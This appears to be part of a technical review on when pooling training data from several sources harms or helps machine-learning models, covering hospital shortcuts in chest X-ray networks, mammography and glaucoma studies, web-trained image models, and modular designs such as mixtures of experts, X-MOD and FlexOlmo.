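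To check whether hospital recognition caused the losses, Compton and colleagues used a crude rule that labels everyone at the hospital with more disease as sick and everyone at the other as healthy. They separated the patients this rule classifies correctly, who are the sick at the first hospital and the healthy at the second, from those it gets wrong. A network that relies on recognising the hospital should become more accurate on the patients the rule gets right and less accurate on the rest, which happened in 37 of the 47 harmful settings.

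This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, but it does not show that their probabilities were wrong. A model with correct base rates and a single cut-off would produce the same pattern, because it needs less evidence to predict disease where disease is common and more where it is rare. Giving each hospital its own cut-off might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. This is plausible because the networks' median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia.

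The direction of the harm also fits the two-hospital example. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added collection compared with the original, the more worst-group accuracy fell. Predictions from a simple formula based on the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but usually hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the medical evidence is weak, though they note that disease labelling may also have differed between the collections.

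The internal features of networks trained to detect disease also revealed which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the features of each trained network, and it could tell any of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in the network's training data. The same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy on disease. In a separate test, a network that saw only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of the X-ray identified the right hospital out of four 73% of the time. Cropping out labels and markers at the edges would therefore not remove the cue.

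All the disease networks had the same medium-sized design, and the paper suggests that a larger one might make better use of the extra data. In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) trained several small language models of different sizes to detect toxic comments and measured performance on comments about particular groups, such as women or Muslims. Adding training comments about other people sometimes lowered that performance. Larger models sometimes reduced the drop, but adding layers made it worse for some groups, even though the deeper models tended to be better overall. The experiment did not test for shortcuts, so it shows only that using a larger model does not reliably fix harm to a subgroup.

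### Equalising the disease rates

If the cue exists because the hospitals have different disease rates, an obvious remedy is to make the rates equal in the training data. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding X-rays, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease. This can remove most of a hospital's data. If hospital B in the example has 10,000 scans, 200 of them from sick patients, the team can keep only 800 healthy scans to match A's rate of 20%, and has to discard the other 9,000.

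In the 47 settings where the second hospital had done harm, balancing gave better worst-group accuracy than plain pooling in 45. The balanced pool beat the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of those. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 settings. Much of this decline probably came from the discarded X-rays. When the researchers held the size of the training set fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of settings, compared with 27% otherwise. They did not try weighting the X-rays differently, which would equalise the rates without discarding anything, though they report that other work found the two methods about equally good.

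Balancing can also leave a cue behind. Across all patients, the hospital no longer predicts disease, but it may still do so among patients whose X-rays look alike. Earlier theory predicts that this can happen when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital was also hardest to identify from the features of the networks for that label (93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the others). This is consistent with the theory, but the evidence comes from only one label.

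Balancing has another drawback if doctors need a probability. A model trained on balanced data gives the ambiguous scan a 56% probability of disease at both hospitals, although only 9% of such patients at B have the disease. It will find more of B's sick patients but raise many more false alarms. This distortion is largest when the hospitals' disease rates differ most, which is also when balancing helped most. The usual correction for label shift restores the right probabilities if the team knows each hospital's actual disease rate.

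### More patients or more similar patients

Pooling can do harm without an obvious shortcut, simply because the added patients differ from the target's. Shen and colleagues, who pooled intensive-care records, describe this as a trade-off between scale and shift, much like the one that the clinic faced with its blood-pressure records. In their simplest case, a hospital has $n_1$ patients of its own and adds others until the total is $n$. Let $\delta_1$ be the distance between its own records and the patients it will treat, and $\delta_2$ the distance for the added records. If distances combine as a weighted average, the distance for the whole training set is

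$$\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1+\left(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

If $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, each added patient moves the training set further from the target. Real distances do not combine this simply, and Shen and colleagues prove a more careful version for a standard family of distance measures.

To estimate the distance between two hospitals, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell their patients apart and used its confidence as the measure. At one hospital, a simple model's overall score rose when data from the three closest hospitals were added, but fell from 0.842 to 0.826 when data from the three furthest were added instead, even though the training set became four times as large. Adding a mixture from all the other hospitals left the score at 0.842.

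The distance is a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with how well a model trained at one worked at the other was only −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. It was still a better guide than differences in patients' age, sex, race or death rate, none of which had a significant correlation. At another hospital, data from even the three furthest hospitals improved a neural network with a memory for sequences. Flexible learners may therefore tolerate more shift, as supporters of broad data would expect, though the gain was small and came from one hospital.

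### Newer medical models

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested an extreme form of pooling. Their target was a Canadian breast-screening programme in which only 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. To give the model more positive cases, they added images of abnormalities from two outside collections but no normal images from either, so every outside image in training had the same label.

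The AUC on the Canadian patients fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed cut-off, the share of suspicious images the model detected fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%, while its accuracy on normal images hardly changed. A classifier built on the same image features could identify the source of an image almost perfectly, although the researchers had processed all the images the same way.

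Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the model drifted towards detecting the source, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. If the model had learned to treat foreign-looking images as suspicious, it should have done very well in further tests where some of the positive cases came from the outside collections, yet it scored only about 0.65. The harm is well established for this set-up, but the cause is less certain. The researchers trained only a simple final layer on top of a fixed network, so a fully trained network might behave differently.

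Pooling can also fail to help. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, used three collections of eye photographs with different colours. One is a saturated orange-red, and 56% of its images show glaucoma. Another is more yellow-brown, and 26% of its images show glaucoma. Networks trained on two collections and tested on the third had an average AUC of 0.695, about the same as the 0.702 for networks trained on one.

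Changing the colours worked better. When Rahman and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of each training image much more strongly than usual, the AUC of networks trained on a single collection rose from 0.702 to 0.754 when tested on the others. Matching every image to one set of reference colours did equally well. Because the random changes are unrelated to glaucoma, they cannot create a new link between colour and the diagnosis. The experiments used small collections and only three repetitions, but the gain was consistent across them.

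Some shortcuts are present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on the NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who still need treatment. Another group found similar results for several newer models trained on both images and text. Adding X-rays from more hospitals would not break the link between drains and collapsed lungs if those hospitals also use drains.

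Adding tasks may create misleading cues, as adding hospitals can. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that a network trained to predict many diseases at once can use signs of one disease to predict another that often accompanies it. Its tests altered real X-rays to add or remove a disease, and the results indicated that leading models of this type may use such shortcuts.

Broader training data did not harm every newer medical model. *BiomechGPT* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that answers clinical questions about recordings of human movement. Adding single-camera recordings to multi-camera ones strongly improved three of its ten tasks and left the others roughly unchanged. Training on ten tasks instead of two did not reduce performance on the original two. These results are a counterexample to the claim that a second source usually does harm, although average scores could hide losses for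 a subgroup.

### Image models trained on the web

The strongest evidence for varied training data comes from general image models. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions from the web, loses much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image than earlier classifiers did. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this robustness mainly to the choice of training data. In its experiments, changing the source of the images had a substantial effect, while the size of the training set, the use of language and the particular training loss were ruled out as explanations.

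*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) tested combinations of six public collections of images and captions, and found that mixing them did not necessarily produce a better model. Mixing diluted the robustness gained from the best single collection. This is compatible with the robustness of CLIP, whose data came from many places. Both results show that it matters which images a model learns from, but neither shows that the number of sources matters.

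Experiments on the effect of variety in pretraining data have given mixed results. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on different parts of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned the networks to recognise wild animals in images from automatic cameras, and tested them on images from cameras that were not in the training data.

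More pretraining images made the networks more robust. But with the total fixed at 60,000 images, having four times as many classes was no better than having four times as many images per class, and pretraining only on inanimate objects worked about as well as pretraining only on animals. By contrast, *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) found that the size of the pretraining set did not predict how well a model did after fine-tuning, while a set with more kinds of medical image appeared to do better than one with more classes but fewer kinds of image. The studies measured different outcomes, so variety may matter more for some targets than for others.

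Narrow training can itself encourage shortcuts. Zhao, Chen and Xu (2026), in *FocaLogic*, compared two image classifiers of the same design, one trained on only ten classes and the other on all of ImageNet. For each test image, they removed parts of the picture to find the smallest sets of regions that preserved the classifier's answer. They measured how much of those regions' area belonged to the object.

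On the same ten classes, the narrow classifier was more accurate but relied more on irrelevant parts of the image. A plausible reason is that it could identify the class without using the object. If the ten classes include geese and boxer dogs but no other water birds, water is enough to identify a goose. The full collection contains many other animals that live in or near water, so water alone is no longer enough. Here, broader data protects the classifier from misleading cues because each background appears with many different classes.

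The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues say they used the same ten-class set in an earlier experiment on biased data. In that set, computer-generated pictures with deliberate biases replaced three of the classes: the guitars were green, the coffee mugs had pure red backgrounds, and the footballs came with a player. If the narrow classifier learned from those pictures, some of its poor focus came from the planted cues rather than from having only ten classes. The narrow classifier also had roughly a hundredth as many training images as the other one. A fair test would use ordinary photographs and give both classifiers the same number of them.

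### What decides the direction

A formula from basic statistics shows when pooling strengthens a cue and when it weakens it. Let $C$ be 1 if an image has the cue and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is yes. Source $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the data, a fraction $c_k$ of its images have the cue, and a fraction $y_k$ have the answer yes. If $\bar c$ and $\bar y$ are the fractions in the whole pool, the covariance between cue and answer is

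$$\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y)=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(C,Y)+\sum_k\alpha_k\,(c_k-\bar c)(y_k-\bar y)$$

The first sum is the average link inside the sources. It shrinks when the added sources lack the link or reverse it, as with the indoor cats, and stays large when every source has it, as with the chest drains. The second sum is the link that pooling itself creates. It is zero if the cue is equally frequent in every source or if the answers are. Adjusting every image to reference colours makes the $c_k$ for colour more equal, and balancing makes the $y_k$ equal.

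Suppose technicians at hospital A place a small metal marker in every X-ray and those at B never do. The marker reveals nothing about disease within either hospital, so the first sum is zero. With equal numbers of X-rays and disease rates of 20% and 2%, the second is

$$\tfrac12(0.5)(0.09)+\tfrac12(-0.5)(-0.09)=0.045$$

and the marker becomes a cue for disease. With only two sources, any difference in both the cue and the answers creates such a link. With many sources, the products can cancel for a cue that several hospitals share, such as a bright image, if bright hospitals have no more disease than dark ones on average. That is the best argument for pooling twenty hospitals instead of two. It gives less protection against a network that recognises each hospital individually, because a hospital with an unusual disease rate remains informative however many others are in the pool.

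Pooling removes a misleading cue when the cue varies independently of the answer across the sources, and creates one when sources that look different also have different answer frequencies. A team can check for the second condition before training its main model by fitting a small classifier to identify each example's source and comparing how often each answer occurs in each source. If the classifier succeeds and the frequencies differ, the team should measure the pooled model's accuracy separately for each answer within each source, and on a source kept out of training.

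## Whether separate modules protect a system or limit it

A network that can identify which source an example came from can wrongly base its predictions on the source, as the X-ray networks did with hospitals. Designers can also use this ability to give each source its own part of the system. Training on one source then leaves the other parts unchanged, so broad data should do less harm. This protection works only if each input reaches the right part, and the separation limits what the system can learn, because parts that share no parameters can't learn from each other's data.

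### Three lines in place of one

A straight line fitted to the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 3 has a mean squared error of 0.45 on inputs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0056 for a line fitted only to that range. Suppose a system instead has three lines and a router that picks one for each input.

| Inputs | Line | Error on its own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $x-\tfrac16$ | 0.0056 |
| 1 to 2 | $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ | 0.0056 |
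| 2 to 3 | $5x-\tfrac{37}{6}$ | 0.0056 |

The errors are equal because $x^2$ bends by the same amount everywhere. The system now covers the whole range and is as accurate between 0 and 1 as the original narrow line.

If the router sends inputs from 0 to 1 to the middle line, the error becomes

$$\int_0^1\Big(x^2-3x+\tfrac{13}{6}\Big)^2dx=\tfrac{241}{180}\approx1.34$$

When the router does this to a fraction $q$ of those inputs, the average error is $\tfrac1{180}+\tfrac43q$, which is worse than the single line's 0.45 once $q$ is above one third. If the mistakes go to the top line instead, each one produces a much larger error (17.3), and the three lines do worse than the single line once the router misdirects more than one input in 39. A router that is usually right can therefore still make the system less accurate than a single line if its mistakes are large enough.

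Inputs between 3 and 4 have no line of their own. The top line is the closest, and its error there is again 1.34. The single line's error on these inputs is 12.45, so the gap in coverage is no reason to prefer it. If the engineers add training examples from this range and the router assigns them to the top line, that line has to fit a range twice as wide, and its error between 2 and 3 rises from 0.0056 to 0.089. The other two lines don't change, so dividing the system confines the harm to one module. Adding a fourth line for the new range would have prevented it.

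Separation also leaves each part with less data. Suppose the noise in the answers has a variance of 100, as in the earlier example, and $3n$ points are spread over the range. Each of the three lines then learns from only $n$ points. Their average error over the whole range is $0.0056+200/n$, compared with $0.45+67/n$ for the single line, so the single line is better when $n$ is below 300. A quadratic has an error of $100/n$, which is lower than that of the three lines at every sample size. All three stretches follow the same rule, and the quadratic can express it, so it learns from every point. Separate modules are most useful when the sources follow different rules, or when the designer cannot use a more flexible model.

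### Conflicting updates in shared units

An older argument for modules concerns the training of neural networks. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, explains that a hidden unit (an internal unit between the inputs and the outputs) is likely to receive conflicting updates when it serves several outputs. With two outputs, standard training changes the unit's weight on input $x_i$ by

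$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,x_i\,s\,(v_1\delta_1+v_2\delta_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the update, $s$ is the unit's sensitivity to its inputs, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are its weights on the two outputs, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the corrections those outputs need. If $v_1\delta_1$ is 0.5 and $v_2\delta_2$ is −0.4, the unit makes only a fifth of the change that task 1 needs, and the change makes task 2 worse. With separate hidden units, each task gets its full correction.

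In 1989, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn tested separate modules on a simplified vision task. A small network had to identify which of nine patterns appeared on a grid of 25 cells, and in which of nine positions. Bullinaria reports that networks with separate hidden units for "what" and "where" learned the two tasks more easily than networks that used all their hidden units for both.

Bullinaria then simulated the evolution of a population of 200 networks. Each network inherited its learning rates and its number of shared units, and the networks that learned best were the most likely to reproduce. The population soon evolved almost completely separate modules. But when Bullinaria changed the error measure used in training from squared error to cross-entropy, the population evolved to share every unit, and these networks learned better than the separated ones had.

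Squared error corrects confident mistakes more slowly than cross-entropy because it multiplies each output's correction by $o(1-o)$, where $o$ is the output, and cross-entropy does not. If the right answer is 0 and the network gives 0.99, the correction is about 0.01 under squared error and 0.99 under cross-entropy. The advantage of separate units in this task therefore came partly from training with squared error.

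Bullinaria's *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity* describes follow-up work in which the error measure evolved along with the design. On the same task, evolution favoured cross-entropy and full sharing with as few as 9 hidden units and as many as 1,000. When the networks had to classify inputs they had never seen, some pairs of tasks favoured separate units and others favoured shared ones.

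Even when designers separate the parts of a system, the parts may not specialise. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested this in small artificial networks and found that separate structure guaranteed specialised function only when the separation was extreme. Specialisation also required an environment whose features could be meaningfully separated, and it was more likely when the network had few resources. Division may therefore work best in small systems, which sharing can also harm most. But designers still need to check what each part has learned, for example by removing it and seeing which tasks suffer.

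### One module per language

Languages are a convenient test of modules because the designer usually knows which language a text is in. In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built X-MOD, a model in which all languages share 270 million parameters and each language also has its own module of 7 million. They compared it with a model of the same design that had a single module for all languages and used the same amount of computation per input.

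Pfeiffer and colleagues trained for longer as they increased the number of languages from 13 to 75, so that the models saw as many examples of the original 13 as before. Any decline could therefore not be caused by seeing fewer examples of those languages. The shared model still got worse, while the modular model kept its performance and improved slightly in some cases.

With 60 languages, the average scores on the original languages were as follows.

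| Test | One shared module | One module per language |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Answering questions (XQuAD) | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Answering questions (MLQA) | 64.2 | 66.7 |

The averages hide some large differences. On recognising names, Swahili rose from 57.2 to 73.4, while Tamil fell from 52.5 to 51.1.

These gains came from extra capacity as well as from separation. Sixty modules bring the total to about 690 million parameters, roughly 2.5 times the shared model's total. Pfeiffer and colleagues matched the two models on computation per input, which makes sense for a team that pays mainly for processing. A team that has to fit the whole model on a small device would need a comparison at equal total size.

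The modules also needed enough training. With 13 languages and a short training run, the shared model performed slightly better than the modular one. When the run was twice as long, the modular model did better on English and almost matched the shared model on the other languages.

Adding modules after shared training did not repair the damage. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a fully shared model for 100,000 steps, then trained a module for each language for 25,000 more. The results closely followed those of the shared model, so the harm was already in the parameters that every language used. The researchers note that this was only one of several reasonable training schedules. Even so, the result suggests that adding specialised modules to an existing system may not fix it.

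To add new languages to X-MOD, the researchers trained only a new module and new word representations and froze the rest of the model. On the sentence-judging test, the model did about as well in these languages as it did when they were part of the original training. Performance in the old languages could not get worse, because none of the parameters they used had changed.

X-MOD avoids routing errors because the user specifies the input's language. Most systems that receive a wide range of inputs have to select a module for each one automatically.

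### Routers that learn

In a *mixture of experts*, some layers of the network contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives expert $i$ a score $r_i(x)$ for input $x$, keeps the $k$ highest scores and turns them into weights $a_i(x)$ that add up to 1. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}a_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

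The router usually learns at the same time as the experts, which can create a vicious circle. An expert that receives few tokens gets little training and stays poor, so the router has little reason to choose it. The standard remedy, as Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, describe it, is to add a penalty for uneven use:

$$n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\,P_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives it. If each token goes to one of four experts, the penalty is 1 when they share the work equally and 4 when a single expert does all of it. But a strong penalty can push tokens towards experts that are less suited to them, and equal traffic doesn't guarantee that every expert is competent.

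*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) shows that experts can help even without extra parameters. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of input, each with its own relevant feature, and the other nine features contain only noise. A single linear model has to read all ten features every time, so it picks up noise from the nine irrelevant ones, while an expert reads only the relevant feature. The ten experts together have ten weights, the same number as the single model.

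With a true weight of 1 on each feature, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the formulas in the paper give a best weight of 0.5 for the single model and about 0.91 for an expert. The expected squared errors are

$$\underbrace{(1-0.5)^2+10\,(0.5)^2(0.1)}_{\text{single model}}=0.50\qquad \underbrace{(1-0.91)^2+(0.91)^2(0.1)}_{\text{right expert}}\approx0.09$$

The proof assumes that the router always picks the right expert. If it picks the wrong one, that expert uses a feature that contains only noise, and the error rises to about 1.08. As with the three lines, separate experts help only if the router is accurate enough. Here they lose their advantage once it misdirects about 41% of the inputs.

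### How routers handle difficult and unfamiliar inputs

Teng and colleagues took a language model with 746 million parameters and, for each token, replaced the experts that the router had chosen with experts from the middle of its ranking. The average loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 4% to 0.07%. Experts therefore can't replace one another, although no working router would choose so badly on every token.

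Teng and colleagues also tried a training method that gives more weight to experts with high losses. It reduced the rise under forced misrouting by only 4.3%. On six families of tests not used in training, it made the experts' losses more even but left their average essentially unchanged (3.157, versus 3.151 for ordinary training).

Routers also make mistakes without being forced to. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choice of experts for a token in trained models with other sets of experts that needed the same computation. The router chose well on tokens that the model predicted with confidence. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, its choices did not indicate which experts would do better, and better sets went unused.

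Some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who samples many alternatives and already knows the right answer will often find one that beats the router by luck. Retraining only the final layer's router provides better evidence. Doing so shifted the success rates of two models on competition mathematics, which suggests that the experts already had some ability that the router wasn't using. However, these were difficult problems rather than a new kind of input, so they only partly test what happens when a system's range widens.

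*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) tests a shift in inputs more directly, using small expert modules added to a language model. On harder or more ambiguous inputs, the router's scores for the experts were closer together, so it had less basis for choosing between them. A system that always used four experts was 50.3% accurate on these inputs. A system that used more experts when the router's confidence was low and fewer when it was high was 53.1% accurate, with the same average computation. On ordinary inputs, the two apparently scored 52.8% and 53.7%, so the flexible system lost much less accuracy on the harder inputs.

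Another approach is to correct the router from past cases. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, argue that routers are brittle under distribution shift because they stay fixed after training. They took reference questions with known answers, adjusted the router's scores to make the right answers more likely, and stored the adjusted scores. For a new input, their method looks up the most similar stored case and uses

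$$r_{\text{final}}=(1-\lambda)\,r+\lambda\,r_{\text{stored}}$$

where $r$ is the router's own score and $\lambda$ is close to 1 for a very similar case and close to 0 for a dissimilar one.

Average accuracy across general, medical and programming questions rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points in three models. The largest statistically clear gain was 4.1 points, for one model on a set of medical questions. The method helps least with unfamiliar inputs, because when an input resembles nothing in the store, $\lambda$ is near zero and the system falls back on the original router.

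Natural routing errors in these experiments reduced performance by a few points at most, far less than forced misrouting did. That fits the three-line example, in which occasional mistakes between neighbours leave most of the benefit of division intact. But all of these tests used inputs the models could already handle to some degree, so they don't show how a router behaves when no expert is suitable.

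### Experts trained apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) take separation further in *FlexOlmo*, which aims to let organisations contribute to a shared language model without handing over their data. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner then trained an expert on its own data alongside a frozen copy of this public model, so that every expert learned to work with the same model. Each expert also has its own router weights, which start from an average representation of its documents. Combining the experts means placing these weights side by side, without training on the pooled data.

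In the main comparison, the experts covered mathematics, code and educational text. The table shows some of the results, including those for two systems in which a language model read each question and sent it to a single independently trained model.

| System | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code model alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
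| One model per question, chosen by OLMo | 40.8 | 41.5 | 20.7 |
| One model per question, chosen by Llama | 40.0 | 21.5 | 17.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Experts trained jointly, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Experts trained jointly, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo kept the mathematics model's skill and avoided the code model's general decline. Its average is about 30% above the public model's, although the abstract reports a 41% improvement.

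The two systems that chose one model per question show how much routing errors can lower scores. Both had the same specialised models to choose from, but the system routed by OLMo scored 41.5 on mathematics and the one routed by Llama scored 21.5. If misrouted questions scored about as well as they did with the public model, OLMo misdirected roughly a fifth of the mathematics questions and Llama about two thirds. FlexOlmo is less exposed to this problem because it routes each token separately in every layer and uses several experts at once.

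The last two rows of the table compare joint training with FlexOlmo's separately trained experts. Joint training on the same data scored 3.7 points higher on average and almost 10 points higher on code, but it used twice as much computation, which could account for part of the gap. With equal computation, the jointly trained system saw only half the data and averaged slightly lower than FlexOlmo, but it still scored 5 points higher on code. FlexOlmo also scored lower on code than the code model did alone, so separate training did not fully protect that skill.

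The experts also could not be completely independent. Without its optional final tuning of the router, FlexOlmo averaged 46.7 overall and scored 51.5 in mathematics. When Shi and colleagues left out the step in which each expert trains alongside the frozen public model, the average fell to 38.8 and the mathematics score to 19.3. Modules that have never trained with a common partner may combine badly even if each is good at its own task.

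Separate modules make a data source easy to remove. In a larger version with seven specialised experts, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. A team that discovers a harmful source in an ordinary model's training data usually has to retrain the model without it.

Modules also have to work together in robots. Bai and colleagues argue that designs with one controller for walking and another for handling objects depend on hand-built connections, become brittle as tasks get more complex and let errors accumulate. If a task needs three parts to work and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 86% of the time. Carrying a load while walking is harder still, because every arm movement affects the robot's balance. More training data for the walking controller can't fix this if the controller receives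 no information about upcoming arm movements.

Their own robot still has a separate low-level controller for balance, so they object mainly to where earlier designers divided their systems. The part of their system that predicts the robot's movement combines specialised experts with a shared one that processes every input. Teng and colleagues' language models also keep some experts active for every token. X-MOD shares most of its parameters among all languages, and FlexOlmo gives all its experts a common public model. Each design has a shared part for what the sources have in common and separate parts for what differs.

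### Modules in the brain

Psychologists disagree about whether evolution divided the human mind in a similar way. Supporters of evolved modularity hold that natural selection built separate mechanisms for jobs such as recognising faces or understanding other people. Others hold that the brain is a universal learning machine, in which genes build a general learning procedure and any specialised parts develop through experience. Both views allow for specialised regions in adults, so finding them does not settle the question.

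The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished between a module's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to process, and its actual domain, all the inputs that now activate it. A mechanism that evolved to recognise faces may also respond to masks and portraits. If a fixed mechanism responds wrongly to a new input, the error comes from a mismatch between its design and that input, and training plays no part. The top line has this problem when it is applied between 3 and 4 without retraining. Broader training data can harm only a module that learns, as when the top line is retrained on the wider range and gets worse between 2 and 3.

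In *Atypical representational change*, Thomas and Richardson contrast innate modules with modules that emerge in childhood as brain areas compete for functions. In one study they describe, infants aged 13 to 17 months responded to single words with both halves of the brain, while at 20 months the response was concentrated in the left half. About 95% of adults process grammar and meaning mainly on the left. Yet children who suffer damage to one side of the brain before about age five to seven still acquire language within the normal range. This suggests that other areas can take over language processing, although researchers still debate how complete the recovery is.

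These findings favour the view that modules develop through experience, so experience could in principle also harm them. But the findings are only indirect evidence about such harm, because studies of infants and of recovery from damage do not compare the same skill with and without extra experience of another kind. The comparison would also need to keep the amount of practice at the original skill equal. Simulated networks can't replace this comparison. Bullinaria found that changing the error measure reversed which design evolved, and warned that this makes it difficult to draw conclusions about brains.
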